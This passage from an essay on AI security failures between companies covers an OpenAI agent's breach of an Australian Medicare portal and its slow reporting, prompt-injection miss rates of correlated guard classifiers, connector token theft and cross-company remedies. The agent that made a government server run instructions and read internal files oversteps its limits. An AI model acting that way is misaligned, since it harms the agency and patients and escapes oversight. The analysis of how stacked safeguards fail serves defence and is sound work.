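| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
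| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials hear of it |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, and counts 84 days from the breach to the email. OpenAI controlled the agent and Services Australia controlled the portal, so each had a chance to detect the intrusion, but neither did for 54 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why government systems had missed the breach.

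OpenAI says that its models took actions it did not intend and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. It discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which partly explains the 54 days but not the 30 days between the discovery and the email.

The form of the notice caused further delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox for vulnerability reports from the public, describing how a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". The email also offered a briefing and said that the model had read internal files. But Services Australia handled it as a vulnerability report, which staff first have to verify, rather than as notice of an intrusion that had already happened. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards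 and criminal penalties*.

OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent similar incidents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review whose findings it did not publish. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). No reporting rule or start date exists yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), although some outlets reported the recommendation as a new duty.

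The government has also proposed a regulator that could penalise frontier AI companies. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that officials must check government systems by March 2027 for weaknesses that agents could exploit. These rules would probably not have helped Salesloft's customers, because a company that makes a sales chatbot is unlikely to count as a frontier developer.

### Relying on another company's safeguard

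Drift's customers relied on Salesloft to keep its tokens safe. The safety of GitHub's connector depended on developers reading approval requests, and MCP's designers relied on other programmers to check input. In each case, one party counted another's safeguard as a layer of defence without knowing how often it failed.

The manufacturer does the same with its guard classifier. Suppose its suppliers report the miss rates from the earlier example, 10% for the classifier and 20% for the model. The manufacturer multiplies these rates and expects 2% of injected emails to succeed. It doesn't know that the guard vendor built the classifier on a smaller model from the same provider.

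Suppose also that half of the classifier's misses come from a weakness that both models acquired from the same training data. Those emails, 5% of the total, get past both layers. The classifier misses another 5% and the model another 15%, for unrelated reasons, among the remaining 95% of emails. The share that gets past both is then:

joint miss = 0.05 + (0.05 × 0.15) / 0.95 ≈ 0.058

Nearly three times as many attacks succeed as the manufacturer expected, although both suppliers reported their figures honestly. If the provider later replaces the model family, both layers may change at about the same time, and the earlier test results will no longer apply to either.

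A different provider would not necessarily solve this, because judges from different companies also missed many of the same actions in Yang's experiment. When the provider is shared, the manufacturer would do better to measure how much the missed actions overlap.

Settings cause a similar problem when each company makes a defensible change based on what it thinks the other is doing. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of attacks, the model 20% and a buyer who reads outgoing mail 30%, all independently, so that 0.6% succeed. After complaints about blocked mail, the guard vendor makes its classifier less strict because it expects customers' models to resist injection anyway, and the classifier's miss rate doubles to 20%. The manufacturer, unaware of this, stops having buyers approve routine messages because it has two automatic layers. Now 4% of attacks succeed, nearly seven times as many.

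### A path that no company sees whole

The manufacturer's attack tree for the stolen bid covered only routes through the assistant. The Drift case suggests a second branch, in which the attacker takes the connector vendor's token for the manufacturer's mail server:

leak = OR( SAND( plant, load together, exit ), SAND( enter vendor, take token, read bids ) )

A choke point found in an attack tree may not block attacks that the tree leaves out. Keeping two suppliers' bids out of the same session was a choke point in the original tree, but it has no effect on the new branch, because an intruder with the token reads the mail directly, without going through the model, the guard classifier or the action gate.

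The manufacturer can't complete this branch by itself. It doesn't know how the vendor stores tokens, isn't allowed to attack the vendor's systems to find out, and can't see the vendor's logs. It controls only the last step, where it could limit the token to newly arrived mail and move old bids elsewhere. A bad connector can also leak data without anyone stealing a token. Help Net Security describes a fake software package that imitated an email integration and silently copied outgoing messages to an attacker.

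Each of the other companies sees a different part. The guard vendor sees the email but not what the assistant does next, the provider can't tell which suppliers are rivals, and the connector vendor sees what looks like an ordinary request to send a message.

Even if the companies pooled what they know, they would disagree about which branch to spend money on. A connector vendor would probably rank the theft of every customer's tokens first, and a provider might worry most about somebody stealing its model or using it to do serious harm. Both would rank the leak of one customer's tender far lower.

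Suppose a leak would cost the manufacturer and the rival supplier a combined $500,000, but cost the connector vendor only a cancelled contract worth $20,000. If a fix costs the vendor $50,000, the vendor saves money by leaving the weakness alone, even if the leak is certain. The fix could become worthwhile for the vendor if enough customers are exposed to the same weakness, or if a contract passes some of their loss on to the vendor. The rival supplier, which may lose most, has no contract with the vendor and no say in anyone's threat model.

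Outsiders can sometimes map the whole path. Invariant's researchers did so for GitHub's connector, which was easier because the connector's code is public and anyone can install the application they used. Nobody outside the manufacturer could do the same for the purchasing assistant.

### Remedies that cross company lines

Each of the four cases allows a rough check of whether a given measure would have changed what happened, though none of them tested a remedy.

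A component inventory is probably the cheapest defence. It lists every outside product in a system, and for an assistant it should also list the model behind each product and every credential a supplier holds. With such a list, a Drift customer could have seen on 20 August which other systems Drift could access, and cut those connections too. The manufacturer would see that its classifier and main model come from the same provider. But an inventory can't show how well any component works, and it goes out of date whenever a supplier changes something without saying so.

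Joint threat models are harder to arrange, since a vendor with thousands of customers won't meet with each of them. The manufacturer could draw the tree itself, send each supplier only the steps that the supplier controls, and ask what guards them. Software may help find the paths. Invariant discovered the GitHub attack with an automated scanner that looks for what it calls toxic agent flows, where an agent is manipulated into unintended actions. That is one success, reported by the scanner's maker, and a scanner can't examine parts of a system that a vendor keeps private.

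Suppliers could also disclose more of their test results. The manufacturer can learn little from overall miss rates about how often the suppliers' misses overlap. If the provider and the guard vendor both ran the same test emails and shared each verdict, the manufacturer could count the emails that got past both. It should treat the count as optimistic, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's estimates from separate tests turned out to be. Vendors can fairly object that publishing their misses would help attackers, but they could share them under a confidentiality agreement. They could also publish a list of known behaviours that they consider intended and don't plan to change. The MCP dispute would have done less harm if developers had learned from the protocol's documentation, rather than from a security firm, that cleaning the input was their job.

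Someone still has to check what suppliers disclose. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in UK regulation. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* adds that outside evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, and that developers themselves judge whether their systems meet their own thresholds. The committee is concerned with the most capable models, but a manufacturer assessing a guard vendor's claims faces much the same problem.

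Shared logs would help after a leak, but pooling them creates another store of bids that someone could steal. It is safer to give each incoming email a reference number that stays with it through every system. Under that number, the guard vendor records its score, the provider records the exact model that answered, and the connector vendor records the resulting call. Each company keeps its own records and looks up a number when another company asks. This works only between companies that have agreed to it beforehand, so it would not have helped Services Australia, which had no reason to expect OpenAI's agent.

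Fixing the model version keeps test results valid for longer if the manufacturer also checks which model answered each call. But newer versions are often better. Claude Opus 5, for example, did better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test. The manufacturer should therefore stay on one version only until it has tested the next, and ask the guard vendor to do the same.

CoSAI assigns one accountable party to each component. A company could also name one person to own each attack path and follow it across every supplier. The Medicare timeline gives some idea of how much this would help. About 93 days passed between the breach and when the prime minister's office heard of it. A known contact at Services Australia could have saved most of the nine days after OpenAI's email, and perhaps some of the 30 days before it if OpenAI was unsure whom to tell. It could not have shortened the first 54 days, when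 nobody had noticed anything.

For the stolen bid, the owner should work at the manufacturer. Of the companies that run the assistant, the manufacturer has the most to lose, and it can block several steps of the attack by itself. The owner can't order a vendor to fix its product, but can refuse to connect that product to the bids.

### How common these failures are

The four cases show that such failures happen and how they unfold, but not how common they are, because nobody knows how many companies run similar connections without trouble or have had trouble and not disclosed it.

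Adding these cases together would produce a meaningless total because they are different kinds of things. Drift was a real theft, which is one incident if one counts attacks and more than 700 if one counts victims. The GitHub attack was a demonstration. OX's figures describe systems that somebody could attack, and the Medicare breach was an accident during a test.

Reporting is also voluntary in many relevant cases. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that AI companies in Australia can still choose whether to disclose a break-in by one of their agents, although OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report. The British committee also found that the UK has no mandatory reporting of incidents or near misses. Police records would not make up for missing reports. Head Topics reports that Australian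 police did not investigate the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Failures between companies may be especially likely to go unrecorded, because each company sees only part of what happened and may not recognise it as a failure. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old runs. If reporting becomes compulsory, the number of known cases will probably rise sharply at first, whether or not failures become more common. Reports of near misses would be the most useful addition, because they would include attacks that one company's safeguard stopped after another's had failed.
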